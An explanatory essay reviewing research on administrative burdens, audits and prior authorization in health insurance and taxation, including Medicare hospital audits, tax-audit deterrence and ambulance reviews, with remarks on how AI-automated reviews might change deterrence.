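Until 2010, a Massachusetts health insurance scheme for people on low incomes chose a plan for anyone who qualified for free insurance but didn't pick one. It then required them to pick a plan themselves by phone, by post or online, though every plan was still free. Shepard and Wagner (2025), in *Do Ordeals Work for Selection Markets?*, found that this extra step reduced new enrolment by 33 percent. There was no similar drop among people with slightly higher incomes, who had always had to choose. When the scheme briefly brought back automatic enrolment later that year, enrolment jumped, and it fell again when the policy ended.

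The people who failed to choose were younger and healthier than those who did, and their medical care cost 44 percent less. They were also poorer and more likely to live in disadvantaged neighbourhoods. Few had other insurance. Shepard and Wagner think the most likely explanations are inattention and forgetting. They found that failing to choose was more common among immigrants and people who seemed to have moved recently.

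Insurance was worth an estimated 28 percent less to these people than to those who chose a plan. By the usual standard the extra step worked, since it kept out people who had less to gain. But these people also cost less to insure. Suppose insurance is worth $900 to a sick person and costs $1,000, and is worth $400 to a healthy person and costs $300. Insuring the healthy person is then worth $100 more than it costs, and insuring the sick person is worth $100 less. If the extra step feels like $500 of trouble, only the sick person will sign up.

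Shepard and Wagner measure how serious this problem is with

β = Cov(C, V) / Var(V)

where V is the value of insuring someone and C is the cost. β is the average fall in cost for each dollar that value falls. If it is above 1, an ordeal that correctly removes the people with the lowest value tends to remove those who offer the best value for money. In the example it is 1.4, and in their estimates for Massachusetts it is often above 1.

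This doesn't mean the scheme should have excluded sick people. If society values each dollar of benefit to someone on a low income at $1.30, both people in the example are worth insuring. Shepard and Wagner similarly find that when the value is above about $1.30, the best policy is to enrol everyone. Massachusetts brought back a form of automatic enrolment in 2022, partly because of discussions with them.

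The same problem could arise with hospital stays, where patients with less need may also need fewer days. It matters less for a single scan, which costs about the same whether or not the patient needs it.

### Why the results differ

Shepard and Wagner write a person's decision in a way that helps explain the differences. People sign up if

W − ε ≥ σ·h

Here W is what the programme is really worth to the person, ε is how much they underestimate it, σ is the size of the burden, and h is how hard that person finds each unit of burden. Of these, a programme's managers control only σ, and the people with the largest W may also have the largest ε or h.

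In Kenya, W was close to zero for households that wouldn't use chlorine, and the task was easy enough for almost everyone else. In Indonesia, the chance of success differed, as in the submission rule, and families could judge that chance well enough for a little trouble to separate them. People don't always judge it so well. Alatas and colleagues mention an experiment with public health insurance in Oregon in which about half of the applicants turned out to be ineligible. Around the closed disability offices, h probably caused much of the harm, because someone who left school early may be unable to complete a form that takes a graduate an hour. Illness could have a similar effect, since a crowded waiting room is harder to bear when you're in pain. In Massachusetts and Pennsylvania, many people seem to have stayed away because they didn't realise what they were missing or never dealt with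 the letter.

In these studies, people applied for themselves. A doctor's office has staff who know the insurer's rules, so it should predict refusals better than a villager would. That could make a small burden better at deterring only weak requests, although a busy office may still give up on sound ones.

### Paperwork and waiting

AI can remove paperwork and waiting more easily than travel or physical examinations, so the evidence on paperwork and waiting matters most here.

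The Pennsylvania experiment most closely resembles automated paperwork. The charity's staff asked questions, filled in the form and checked documents, which is roughly what an AI assistant could do. They spent an average of 47 minutes on the phone with each caller who went on to apply. About 60 percent of callers with this help applied, compared with 31 percent of callers who had received only the letter.

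In the invented example of world A, making requests effortless brought in many unsound ones, and the approval rate fell by about ten percentage points. Nothing like that happened in Pennsylvania, where the refusal rate was 23 percent without any help and 26 percent with it, a difference that could be chance. Finkelstein and Notowidigdo note that the Indonesian and disability studies also found that the difficulty of applying had little or no effect on refusal rates. This is good evidence that easier paperwork need not bring in many unsound requests. It is weaker evidence about a review that anyone can approach, because the Pennsylvania researchers had contacted only people who probably qualified. The mix of applicants in Pennsylvania also changed a lot even though the approval rate hardly moved. With help, three times as many people applied, and they were noticeably less poor.

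Waiting can mean queuing for help or waiting for an answer, and the two may keep out different people. Deshpande and Li found that after some offices closed, crowding at the remaining ones mattered more than longer journeys or the difficulty of finding information. Software that answered routine questions and shortened those queues would probably bring back people who qualify. Alatas and colleagues cite a natural experiment by Parsons (1991) in which, when disability insurance decisions were delayed longer, the people who applied had higher death rates in later years. The delay had apparently put off healthier people, as the theory of ordeals predicts, but it also made the sickest applicants wait longer for their money. In Indonesia, longer waits at the registration site had no detectable effect on how much the programme reduced poverty.

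The Indonesian results also suggest that most of the useful selection comes from the first part of a burden. Making people travel further kept out rich and poor alike, whereas replacing the short trip with home visits for everyone would have let in families who were less poor. If reviews work the same way, an insurer could cut a forty-minute form to five minutes and lose little useful selection, as long as doctors still expected the reviewer to refuse unsound requests. Cutting the last five minutes could have a larger effect, because only the consequences of a refusal would then discourage doubtful requests.

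## How much does the prospect of being checked change behaviour?

The economist Gary Becker set out the standard theory of deterrence in 1968, with crime in mind. In its simplest form, a person breaks a rule if

g > d·F

where g is the gain from breaking it, d is the chance of detection and F is the penalty. For an audit, d is the chance that someone checks multiplied by the chance that the check uncovers the problem.

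Suppose a hospital makes $500 by admitting a patient who could have gone home. Auditors check 4 percent of admissions and recognise three quarters of the unnecessary ones they check, so the chance of detection, d, is 3 percent. If detection costs the hospital $6,000, its expected loss is $180, and the admission is still profitable. To make it unprofitable, the auditors would have to check more than 11 percent of admissions, or the penalty would have to exceed about $16,700.

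People decide before the check happens, so their behaviour depends on how likely they think they are to be caught. A two-second review deters as much as a two-week one if requesters think it is just as likely to catch them and a refusal sets them back just as much. But a fast refusal can be less of a setback, because a doctor who gets one instantly can reword the request and try again while the patient is still in the room.

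Auditors' records, like an insurer's log, don't measure deterrence. Suppose hospitals submit 1,000 claims a month, and 100 of them overcharge by $1,000 each. An auditor who checks a random tenth of the claims recovers about $10,000 a month. Once hospitals hear about the audits, they submit only 40 such overcharges a month, and the auditor recovers about $4,000. The auditor now recovers less, but overcharging has fallen by $60,000 a month. If the audits deterred every overcharge, the auditor would recover nothing.

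### Hospitals on either side of a border

*Monitoring for Waste* (Shi, 2023) measured both the money auditors recovered and the claims hospitals stopped making. From 2011, Medicare let four private firms reclaim payments for unnecessary hospital admissions. Each firm covered one region of the United States and earned between 9 and 12.5 percent of the payments it corrected. Its software flagged suspicious claims, and usually a nurse or medical coder then read the records. In 2011, 57 percent of these manual reviews found nothing wrong. If a claim was ruled improper, the hospital had to repay the money but paid no fine. Hospitals didn't need approval before admitting a patient, so the effort of applying for it can't explain a fall in admissions, although the trouble of answering auditors may have contributed.

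Some audit firms audited far more than others. Shi compared hospitals with neighbours up to 100 miles away on the other side of a regional border. One Oklahoma hospital had 1.44 percent of its admissions audited, while its neighbours in Kansas averaged 5.42 percent. Audit firms target hospitals that make more mistakes, so Shi predicted each hospital's audit rate from the rate at other hospitals in its state.

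Auditing one percentage point more of admissions reduced admissions by about 2 percent by 2012. Stays of two days or less, which Medicare was most worried about, fell by 4.6 percent. The average fall in all admissions from 2011 to 2015 was 1.5 percent, which is not statistically significant, so the size of the effect is less certain than the pattern over time.

The table shows how a one-point rise had affected the average hospital by 2015. Medicare later offered to return part of the reclaimed money to hospitals that dropped their appeals, so the two columns show Shi's calculations of the savings with and without those refunds.

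| | With refunds | Without refunds |
|---|---|---|
| Medicare's spending on the audits | $88,000 | $88,000 |
| Payments reclaimed | $232,000 | $721,000 |
| Savings from admissions that never took place | about $1.85 million | about $1.85 million |
| Share of savings due to deterrence | 89% | 72% |
| Total saved per dollar of monitoring | $24 | $29 |
| Reclaimed per dollar of monitoring | about $2.60 | about $8.20 |

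The last row is the money that would appear in an auditor's own records. According to a summary of the study from the University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute, policymakers judged the programme by this money alone. On the more cautious assumption, they missed about nine tenths of the savings.

Hospitals spent between $178 and $218 on compliance for every $1,000 that Medicare saved. Their administrative costs rose by 1.5 percent in 2011 and soon fell back, which suggests that most of the money went on one-off investments. Some hospitals bought software that compares a patient's record with the insurer's rules while the doctor is deciding whether to admit them.

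### Arriving after midnight

Fewer admissions could mean less waste or worse health for patients. To find out which, Shi used a 2013 rule that barred auditors from questioning the need for any stay that lasted past two midnights, counting from arrival in the emergency department. A patient who arrives at 11.30 p.m. passes the second midnight after 24.5 hours, while one who arrives at 12.30 a.m. has to stay 47.5 hours. The later patient is therefore more likely to have a stay that auditors can question, although the two are otherwise much alike.

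In Florida, the rule lowered the admission rate for patients who arrived after midnight by 0.7 percentage points, relative to those who arrived just before midnight. The share under observation, which Medicare classes as outpatient care, rose by the same amount, and hospitals sent no more patients straight home. Among patients of moderate severity, for whom the decision was presumably hardest, admissions fell by as much as 25 percent. Neither this group nor patients overall became more likely to return to a hospital within thirty days.

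This is fairly good evidence that the audits mostly deterred admissions of little value. But return visits are a rough measure of harm, and Shi couldn't see deaths in the Florida records. The patients also stayed in the hospital under observation instead of being admitted, so a prior authorization that stops a treatment altogether could do more harm. Because Medicare still pays for observation, moving a patient there saves less than the full price of an admission.

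### After an audit and before one

Audits can change the behaviour of people who have been audited, which economists call specific deterrence, and of people who only fear an audit, which they call general deterrence. Shi's comparison of neighbouring hospitals combines the two effects, because a hospital with an aggressive auditor has been audited more and can expect more audits.

In *A Welfare Analysis of Tax Audits Across the Income Distribution*, Boning, Hendren and colleagues (2023) measured specific deterrence among American taxpayers. They compared people the tax agency had randomly picked for audit with similar people it hadn't picked. The audits brought in an average of $1,026 at the time, and the audited people then paid about $300 a year more than the others for the next 14 years. At a 3 percent discount rate, those later payments were worth $3,258, or 3.2 times the original sum.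 An agency that counted only the money collected at the audit would miss about three quarters of the total, and more if fear of an audit also led other people to pay more.

Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011), in *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, tested both effects in Denmark. The tax authority thoroughly audited a random half of more than 40,000 people and did not audit the rest. The following year, it sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people in both halves. Both the audits and the letters led people to declare more self-reported income. Neither affected income that employers and banks reported for them, where there was hardly any evasion to deter. Shi puts the later gain from the Danish audits at 42 cents for every dollar the auditors added to tax bills. This is lower than the American figure largely because it covers only one year.

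After an insurer stops reviewing requests, doctors who have had years of questions from reviewing nurses may keep their habits for a while, as audited taxpayers do. Doctors who start work later have no such experience, so only the fear of a check could influence them. The Danish results suggest that this threat matters less when the information comes from someone other than the person being checked. If an insurer's AI gets test results directly from a laboratory, the doctor has little opportunity to misreport them.

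Becker's formula, in which people weigh gains against expected penalties, doesn't always explain how they respond to the prospect of being checked. For *Tax Audits as Scarecrows*, Bergolo, Ceni and colleagues (2023) worked with a tax authority that sent letters to 20,440 small and medium-sized firms. Information about audits made firms pay more tax, but not in the way the formula would predict. In an earlier version, Bérgolo, Ceni and colleagues (2017) suggest that the messages caused fear, which led people to neglect the odds. If so, an official-looking letter might deter people more than an accurate check they don't notice. Making a review less visible could then weaken deterrence even if the true chance of detection stayed the same, because nothing would remind people of the reviewer.

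### Auditors in every village

People can still cheat when they know they will be checked. *Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007) reports an experiment in 608 Indonesian villages that were about to surface a dirt road. Each village normally had about a 4 percent chance of a government audit. Olken told a randomly chosen group of villages, after they had received the money but before work began, that auditors would definitely come.

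To measure theft, engineers dug samples from the finished roads and estimated how much material the builders had used. They also asked suppliers about prices and villagers about wages. The gap between the estimated cost and the village's accounts was 27.7 percent of spending in villages with the usual chance of an audit and 19.2 percent in villages that expected one. Most versions of the analysis gave a reduction of about eight or nine percentage points, though one gave only 4.8 points, which could be due to chance.

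The threat of an audit seems to have caused the reduction. In some villages, auditors came during construction and could have made officials correct problems. In others, they came only after the engineers had taken their measurements. Olken found no significant difference between the two groups of villages.

Becker's formula can help explain why almost a fifth of the money was still missing where an audit was certain. The auditors reported problems in 90 percent of villages, but most were problems like missing receipts, which don't prove theft. Prosecutions were rare. The main penalty was that auditors read their findings aloud at a village meeting, which could embarrass an official or lead the village head to lose an election. Where the head faced re-election within two years, the estimated share of missing money fell to about 6 percent. An automated review that sent its findings privately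 to the requester would lose this kind of penalty, however good it was at detection.

Officials may also have switched to giving relatives jobs on the project, since auditors checked the accounts and the road but not who had worked on it. About 30 percent of households had someone in a paid job on the project. In villages that expected an audit, the project head's relatives were 14 percentage points more likely to have such a job than in other villages, and relatives of village officials were 8 points more likely. Olken thinks favouritism is a more likely explanation than officials wanting workers they could trust, partly because audits had no similar effect for villagers with many social connections, who should also have been reliable workers. Overall theft still fell, so any shift to jobs for relatives only partly replaced it. In a medical review, a machine that checked only whether the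 file was complete could similarly move the problem to whatever the file doesn't cover.

An official check may also make other people less watchful. Olken's experiment also tested inviting villagers to meetings about the accounts, which had little effect on theft overall. Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista (2020) reanalysed the data in *Monitoring Corruption* and found that involving villagers reduced missing spending substantially, but only where no audit was planned. If colleagues in a clinic behave the same way, some might start questioning doubtful scans once they know the insurer has stopped checking, which would offset part of the lost deterrence.

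### When a check finds nothing

In a review that approves nearly everything, most checks find nothing wrong, and some tax research suggests that such checks can backfire. Beer, Kasper and colleagues (2019), in *Do Audits Deter or Provoke Future Tax Noncompliance?*, studied 2,453 audited self-employed Americans. Those who had to pay more tax reported 64 percent more taxable income the next year than similar people who weren't audited. Those who didn't have to pay more reported 15 percent less, and that shortfall grew to 21 percent after three years. Gemmell and Ratto (2012), in *Behavioral responses to taxpayer audits*, found a similar split after random audits in Britain.

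Comparisons based on the result of an audit are weaker than those between audited and unaudited people, because nobody assigns the result at random. British taxpayers who passed an audit might have reported less afterwards even without one. Beer and colleagues tried to solve this problem by matching the people who passed with a separate comparison group, but matching can't remove differences that don't appear in tax records. In some other countries, people who passed an audit reported about as much afterwards as they would have without one.

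A fall could have several causes. Some people who passed had probably evaded tax and learned that an auditor could miss it. Others may have resented the audit. People may also assume that a second audit is unlikely to follow the first, a mistake that researchers call the bomb-crater effect, after soldiers who shelter in fresh craters. In an experiment in *Tax Compliance After An Audit* (Kasper and Rablen, 2022), people lowered their estimate of the risk after an audit when their behaviour did not affect whom the auditors picked.

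The bomb-crater effect shouldn't arise when an insurer reviews every request, since there is no gap between checks in which doctors could feel safe. It could appear if the insurer switched to occasional random audits. Under any kind of review, a doctor who gets a weak request approved has reason to think the next one will succeed too, and faster answers let doctors find out sooner what the reviewer misses.

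### Audits by post

Tax agencies have already made many of their checks cheaper and less visible. In the 1990s, the US tax agency conducted more than 80 percent of its audits of individuals in person. By 2023, it conducted about 85 percent by post, according to Beer, Erard and colleagues (2025), in *Tax Audits and Their Effects on Tax Compliance*. An audit costs the agency an average of $6,418 in person and $564 by post. In a survey of people the agency had audited by post, most said they had never been audited.

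Beer and colleagues compared about 17,000 self-employed people whose 2014 tax returns were audited with similar people whose returns weren't. "Early" audits began before the person filed the next year's return, and "late" audits began afterwards.

| | Change in tax reported afterwards |
|---|---|
| In person, early | +42% (about $2,500) |
| In person, late | +21% (about $1,600) |
| By post, early | −3% ($71) in the first year, −6% ($127) in the second |
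| By post, late | +26% ($1,294) |

In-person audits worked every time, but postal audits worked only when they came late. The researchers don't know why. Letters being impersonal or narrow can't fully explain it, because the late ones were too.

Cheap checks can still be worth the money. About half of postal audits are early, so the average postal audit raised later tax by roughly $600 in a year, which is more than it cost. An audit in person cost several times what it added to the tax reported in a year. The comparison is rough, because the agency chooses different people for each kind and audits in person also collect money directly. But an agency can send eleven letters for the price of one visit. An insurer that replaced nurses with software could similarly afford to check far more requests, and might deter more unsound ones overall if doctors noticed the checks. The survey suggests that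 many doctors wouldn't notice unless the insurer told them.

### How long the effect lasts

In the 2019 study by Beer and colleagues, audits raised reported income across everyone studied by about 10 percent after one year but only 2 percent after three. They also describe American research by DeBacker and colleagues, in which the improvement after random audits lasted three years and then disappeared. Boning and colleagues saw no clear decline over 14 years. The two kinds of audit may differ, and self-employed people have more freedom than most to start underreporting again.

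After Medicare sharply cut its hospital audits in 2014 and then paused them, admissions didn't recover. Hospitals had already bought the software and perhaps changed their routines. They also knew that auditors could look back three years, so an admission during the pause could still cost them money later. By contrast, when the two-midnights rule protected many patients' stays from audit, hospitals seem to have admitted more of the patients who arrived before midnight. Shi suggests they expected this protection to be permanent. An insurer that announces automatic approval would be making a similar promise, so doctors might respond quickly. If it reserved the right to check old approvals, some deterrence would probably last longer.

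Requesters can also find out for themselves that the chance of a check is small, which is harder for taxpayers. The American tax agency audits about 1 percent of self-employed people each year. At that rate, someone who files for 30 years has about a 74 percent chance of never being audited. They can learn little from their own experience about whether the true rate is 1 percent or 3 percent, so an exaggerated fear of audits can last a lifetime.

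A doctor's office has much more experience of being reviewed. Suppose it sends 200 requests a year and the insurer normally refuses 5 percent of them. If the insurer starts approving everything without announcing it, the office will see about 50 approvals in a row within three months. Under the old review, the chance of 50 straight approvals was about 8 percent. After six months the office will have seen about 100 in a row, which had a 0.6 percent chance under the old review, and anyone paying attention will suspect that requests are no longer being reviewed. An office that rarely submitted unsound requests would take longer to notice, but it would have less reason to change what it asks for.

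## What happened when medical reviews were added, faked or dropped?

In 1989, a health insurance plan in New York City gave some of its members a sham review that approved every request. *Effect of Utilization Review in a Fee-for-Service Health Insurance Plan* (Rosenberg, Allen and colleagues, 1995) compared 3,743 of these members with 3,702 others whose requests went through real review. Neither the patients nor their doctors knew which group they were in. The plan paid doctors for each service, so they earned more by doing more.

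For certain procedures, the plan required a second opinion from another doctor on whether the patient needed the procedure. The group under real review had 1,255 of these procedures, about 7 percent fewer per person than the sham group, which had 1,365. Little else differed between the groups.

The experiment removed only the refusals. Doctors in the sham group still had to ask and still expected someone to read what they sent, so the result may not be a good reason for an insurer to approve everything.

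| | Doctors have to ask | Doctors expect a check | Reviewers refuse requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real review | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sham review | Yes | Yes | No |
| No review | No | No | No |

Comparing real review with sham review measures the effect of refusals. Measuring the sentinel effect or the burden of asking also requires a group that faces no review. The New York experiment had no such group, and Rosenberg and colleagues noted that they therefore couldn't detect a sentinel effect.

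Doctors would also have found it hard to spot the sham reviews. By the time the study appeared, more than 90 percent of American health insurance plans reviewed care, so most of these doctors were probably dealing with real reviewers for their other patients.

### Second opinions and other early claims

Mandatory second-opinion programmes for surgery are older than most other kinds of utilization review. Their supporters claimed that they had a sentinel effect, meaning that surgeons proposed fewer operations because they knew a second doctor would review them. To show this, a study has to find that operations fell by more than the number second doctors advised against, and by more than they would have fallen without the programme. Suppose a plan pays for 1,000 operations one year and 900 the next, and second doctors advised against 30. The sentinel effect might explain the other 70, but so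 might newer treatments replacing surgery or younger employees joining the plan.

Few studies could distinguish between these explanations. The Institute of Medicine wrote in 1989 that research on private second-opinion programmes was even less likely than research on other reviews to include a comparison group. It also found that those involved didn't clearly expect the programmes to save much money. They mainly hoped patients would be better informed when deciding about surgery. The sentinel effect of these programmes is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. The New York result doesn't strengthen that evidence, because surgeons in both groups expected a second opinion, but it does suggest that real scrutiny of these procedures prevented some of them.

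The claimed effects of other early reviews looked smaller when researchers used a comparison group. One review firm reported that hospital days at a large food and chemical company fell by a third in two years, from 579 to 389 per 1,000 people covered. But hospital use was falling across the country as more treatment moved to outpatient clinics. The table shows some comparisons that the Institute of Medicine collected.

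| | With review | Without review |
|---|---|---|
| Blue Cross and Blue Shield of Massachusetts, hospital days | −24% | −12% |
| A review firm's study for one insurer, hospital days | −14% | −7% |
| Aetna, hospital days | −4% | −2% |
| Aetna, hospital admissions | −8% | −1% |

In all three comparisons, hospital days fell half as much for people without review as for people with it. Estimates of the return on reviews also varied with the method of comparison. Deere & Company, the tractor maker, had no comparison group and estimated that it saved $11 for every dollar it spent. RCA, the electronics company, introduced review for only about half of its employees and their families, and estimated a return of $4. An analysis for a union and the State of Michigan, which compared hospital use with a forecast based on earlier years, put the return at $2.27.

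In one of the more careful early estimates, Feldstein and colleagues found that prior review reduced hospital admissions by 13 percent and total medical spending by 6 percent, after allowing for differences in employees, benefits and local health care. The reduction happened once and had little effect on later growth. Only groups that had used a lot of care beforehand showed a significant fall. Some of that fall may be chance, because an employer that buys a review after an unusually expensive year will probably spend less the next year anyway.

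If both the 13 percent and the New York result are right, most of the fall in admissions comes from requests that doctors changed or never made, rather than from refusals. But employers choose whether to buy a review, and those that do may be cutting costs in other ways too. The two studies also covered different people in different years.

### How many requests never arrive?

*Rationing Medicine Through Bureaucracy* (Brot, Burn and colleagues, 2024) had the comparison that New York lacked. It studied people on low incomes with Medicare drug insurance, which private companies provide. If someone's plan closes or becomes too expensive for the government subsidy, Medicare assigns them a new one at random unless they choose their own. Of the people studied, 91 percent were in the plan Medicare had picked for them.

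Plans differ in which drugs need prior authorization. In New York in 2009, these patients had nine possible plans. Six covered the cholesterol drug Lipitor, and two of those six required prior authorization for it. Brot and colleagues compared drug use among patients in the same region and year whose plans covered the same drug, some with prior authorization and some without. Prices can't explain the differences in use, because these patients pay almost nothing for covered drugs.

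Requiring approval for a drug reduced the number of people who took it by 26.9 percent. Patients replaced about half of the lost use with another drug of the same type and did not replace the rest.

Brot and colleagues could see which prescriptions patients filled but not which requests doctors made. Their figures still limit how much of the fall refusals can explain. Suppose 100 people would take a drug if nobody had to ask. Under prior authorization, about 73 of them take it. If the insurer refuses a share r of requests, then

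requests = 73.1 / (1 − r)

The rest of the 100 never asked. Brot and colleagues took refusal rates of 1.5 to 15 percent from earlier research and considered 4 percent the most suitable. The table uses these rates, assuming that each patient's doctor asks at most once and that everyone who gets approval takes the drug.

| Refusal rate | Requests | Refused | Never requested | Share of the fall due to refusals |
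|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | 74 | 1 | 26 | 4% |
| 4% | 76 | 3 | 24 | 11% |
| 7.5% | 79 | 6 | 21 | 22% |
| 15% | 86 | 13 | 14 | 48% |

At a refusal rate of 4 percent, about nine tenths of the fall is due to people not making requests. Even at a refusal rate of 15 percent, the share is slightly more than half. Brot and colleagues conclude that a high approval rate doesn't mean prior authorization has little effect on what patients receive.

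Refusal rates in this range are realistic, at least for other kinds of care. Medicare Advantage insurers refused 7.7 percent of nearly 53 million requests in 2024, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024*. Patients and doctors appealed only 11.5 percent of those refusals, although 80.7 percent of appeals succeeded. They may have appealed mainly when they had a strong case, but some of those who didn't appeal would probably have won.

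The missing drug requests may have a cause other than a sentinel effect. Brot and colleagues think many patients learn at the pharmacy that a drug needs approval and never go back to the doctor. In an industry survey they cite, 83 percent of requests began after a patient had run into the requirement, and 17 percent began when the doctor wrote the prescription. A patient who gives up at the pharmacy probably hasn't thought about what a reviewer would say, and the doctor may never hear about it. Such patients are more like the people in Massachusetts who never got round to choosing a free health plan than like a surgeon who worries about a colleague's opinion. Consistent with this, approval requirements mostly discouraged people from starting a drug and had less effect on those who had taken it the year before.

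### Savings and paperwork

Brot and colleagues estimate that prior authorization reduced drug spending by $96 per person a year, or 3.6 percent, while the paperwork cost about $10 per person. The paperwork estimate assumes that each request costs the doctor's office $18.53 and the insurer $3.95, figures from a 2012 industry survey. The conclusion that the savings exceed the paperwork costs doesn't depend much on these figures. The two would be about equal if each request cost $200 and insurers refused 15 percent of requests.

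The savings are large partly because insurers mostly restrict expensive drugs that few people take, so each approval form has a good chance of preventing a large bill. In a simulation where all other covered drugs needed approval too, the extra paperwork cost more than it saved. About nine tenths of the people who gave up one of these drugs would have taken nothing instead.

Comparing $96 with $10 leaves out what the drugs were worth to the people who went without. To estimate that, Brot and colleagues looked at how drug use changed among similar people when a subsidy cut the price they paid. By this measure, requiring approval discourages as much use as charging $441 per prescription. The loss was about $56 per member a year if the people who gave up their drugs were those who valued them least, and about $207 if they were a random selection of users. The savings after paperwork were $86,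 which falls between these two estimates, so whether prior authorization did more good than harm depends on who went without.

Brot and colleagues found mixed evidence on whether approval requirements select well. The requirements reduced use less for types of drugs that usually bring large benefits, such as heart medicines and antidepressants, which suggests some useful selection. They reduced use more among older and non-white patients. Among the sickest patients, those with at least five chronic conditions, 79 percent of the lost use moved to a similar drug, compared with 38 percent among people with none. The estimates of health effects were too imprecise to show whether patients ended up better or worse.

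### Did the right patients go without?

*Managing Drug Use Through Administrative Burden* (Alpert and Sun, 2025) came closer to identifying the patients who lost out. It studied the use of drugs for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) among children and young adults on Medicaid in Pennsylvania. Some plans required approval only at certain ages. UnitedHealth's plan required it for children under 6, and others required it from age 18 or 21. Patients a month under 21 are much like those a month over, so a sudden change in use at that age is probably due to the review. Plans without these age limits showed no such change.

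Requiring approval reduced use of the drugs by 14.7 percent on average. The reduction ranged from 7.7 percent at age 6, which could be chance, to 29.4 percent at age 21, where the plan also required evidence that the patient had tried its preferred drugs. Patients who still got the drugs waited 2.4 days longer.

Alpert and Sun used a freedom of information request to get the insurers' approval rules, which are usually private. The main requirement was an ADHD diagnosis. Many diagnoses don't appear in insurance records, so the researchers also counted patients as qualifying if a statistical model predicted they had one. Use fell by 17.6 percent among patients who seemed to qualify and by 24.2 percent among those who didn't. The first group accounted for about 81 percent of the total fall because it included most users.

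The review had few unsound prescriptions to stop. Alpert and Sun's figures imply that about 85 percent of users would have seemed to qualify if nobody had needed approval. If users had lost the drug at random, about 85 percent of those who lost it would therefore have been patients who qualified, and the review did only slightly better.

Alpert and Sun's figures also give a rough idea of how much the approval rules added to the fall. They assume that the trouble of asking has about the same effect on both groups. If so, it accounts for 17.6 points of the 24.2 percent fall among patients who didn't qualify. Refusals and the fear of refusal account for the other 6.6 points, or only about 5 percent of the total fall across both groups.

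This split is less certain than the fall itself, because Alpert and Sun couldn't see requests or refusals. A diagnosis doesn't guarantee approval, so insurers may have refused some of the patients who seemed to qualify. When Alpert and Sun used stricter definitions, such as counting only patients who had taken ADHD drugs before, prescriptions to qualifying patients still fell, but by less. The share of lost prescriptions that were sound is therefore probably below 81 percent, though still large.

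The insurance officials who spoke to GAO about scans said that reviews teach doctors to order more sensibly. Alpert and Sun tested a similar idea by looking at patients who didn't need approval but whose doctors mostly treated patients who did. These patients' use of the drugs didn't change at the age limits. But the test could only detect a sudden change. If years of review had made doctors more careful with patients of every age, they would prescribe less both above and below the age limits, so the test would miss the effect.

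Doctors with more experience of the paperwork also didn't seem more willing to do it. When a patient needed approval, use fell by 17.2 percent if the doctor's main insurer had the same age limit and by 8.1 percent if it didn't. Alpert and Sun think the accumulated forms wear doctors down. But the effect on patients shrank over the following months, so some probably got their drugs later.

### Ambulance rides to dialysis

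Medicare's review of ambulance rides had a much larger effect, and most of it seems to have been useful. Patients whose kidneys have failed usually go to a clinic three times a week for dialysis, a treatment that cleans the blood. Medicare pays for an ambulance only if the patient can't safely travel any other way, but for years it rarely enforced this rule. Between 2003 and 2014, the number of rides more than tripled while the number of patients grew by 54 percent. *Ambulance Taxis* (Eliason, League and colleagues, 2025) describes lawsuits that accused companies of paying patients to ride.

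Medicare began requiring prior authorization for regular ambulance rides in New Jersey, Pennsylvania and South Carolina in December 2014, and in five more states and Washington, DC, in 2016. Spending on dialysis rides fell by 68 percent almost immediately and stayed low. The official *Evaluation of the Medicare Prior Authorization Model* (Asher, Contreary and colleagues, 2021) found that use of regular ambulance rides by patients with kidney failure or severe pressure ulcers fell by 72 percent, which saved $746 million on rides by the end of 2019.

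Neither study separates refusals from requests that nobody made. In a survey for the evaluation, ambulance companies in the first three states said that, on average, reviewers approved 36 percent of their requests the first time, approved another 31 percent after the company resubmitted them, and never approved 29 percent. If rides fell from 100 to 28 and reviewers finally refused 29 percent of requests, companies would have made about 39 requests and reviewers would have refused 11. The other 61 rides would have disappeared without a request. This estimate is rough because only 92 companies in those states answered, and they were describing the early period.

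Refusals became rarer as companies learned the rules. Staff at the firms that review requests for Medicare said they received far fewer requests for ineligible patients and that the paperwork had improved. Refused payment claims for non-emergency rides rose at first but fell back to their old level within two years, while the number of rides stayed low. This is a real example of the hypothetical world A, where the review keeps most unsound requests out of the log.

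Many requests disappeared because the companies that would have made them stopped providing these rides. In the first three states, 45 percent of the companies stopped within a year. They were mostly small and depended heavily on this work. If Medicare dropped the review, rides might not return quickly, just as hospital admissions didn't recover when Medicare paused its audits.

Eliason and colleagues also found that prior authorization worked much better than taking companies to court. Criminal cases reduced spending on rides in the surrounding area by about 19 percent, and civil cases had no detectable effect. In Becker's formula, the chance of detection was low, and so was the penalty, because the companies often had little money to lose. Under prior authorization, companies gain nothing from an unjustified ride because Medicare doesn't pay for it.

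Patients' health doesn't seem to have suffered overall. Neither study found more hospital admissions or deaths, and the evaluation found no rise in emergency visits. But the 72 percent fall in rides may well have included some that patients needed. An older federal audit found that 25 percent of all ambulance rides Medicare paid for in 2002 broke its rules, though the share was probably much higher for dialysis rides in these states by 2014.

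Staff at treatment sites said some patients missed or delayed treatment. One ambulance company described a man with several missing limbs whom it had driven to dialysis and wound care for about a year. Shortly after he died, the company learned that reviewers had refused further rides because nobody had written in his records that he couldn't walk. The company said the same records had been good enough for months. Ambulance companies had an interest in complaining, but in the later states, 46 percent of the companies, doctors and clinic staff who answered a survey thought the rules were too narrow, and 12 percent thought they were too broad.

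The transport company requests approval, but it needs a doctor to explain why the patient can't travel by other means. One reviewer said doctors had "no skin in the game", since Medicare pays them whether or not it approves the ride. Some doctors also thought they were being asked whether the patient needed dialysis, rather than the ride. Valid requests can therefore be denied even when everyone agrees about the patient's condition.

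The ambulance and ADHD reviews differ most in the requests they covered. Many of the ambulance rides were unjustified, and the companies could usually tell whether a patient was able to sit in a car. Most of the ADHD prescriptions were for patients who seemed to qualify, so extra paperwork was almost bound to affect those patients.

### When insurers drop a review

UnitedHealth's Pennsylvania plan required approval for Vyvanse, a popular branded ADHD drug, until a child's sixth birthday. While the requirement applied, doctors prescribed cheaper drugs instead. The average price of the ADHD drugs that patients received was about 23 percent lower, and total spending was 16 percent lower. When the requirement ended, many children switched drugs, but the number taking any ADHD drug changed little, so an insurer that counted only patients would have concluded that dropping the review made almost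 no difference.

Dropping a review can also let patients get treatment they should have had all along. This may have happened with the addiction medicine buprenorphine-naloxone, since removing prior authorization for it was associated with fewer hospital admissions. That fits the model in Brot and colleagues' study, in which approval requirements do the most harm when the patient's alternative is no treatment.

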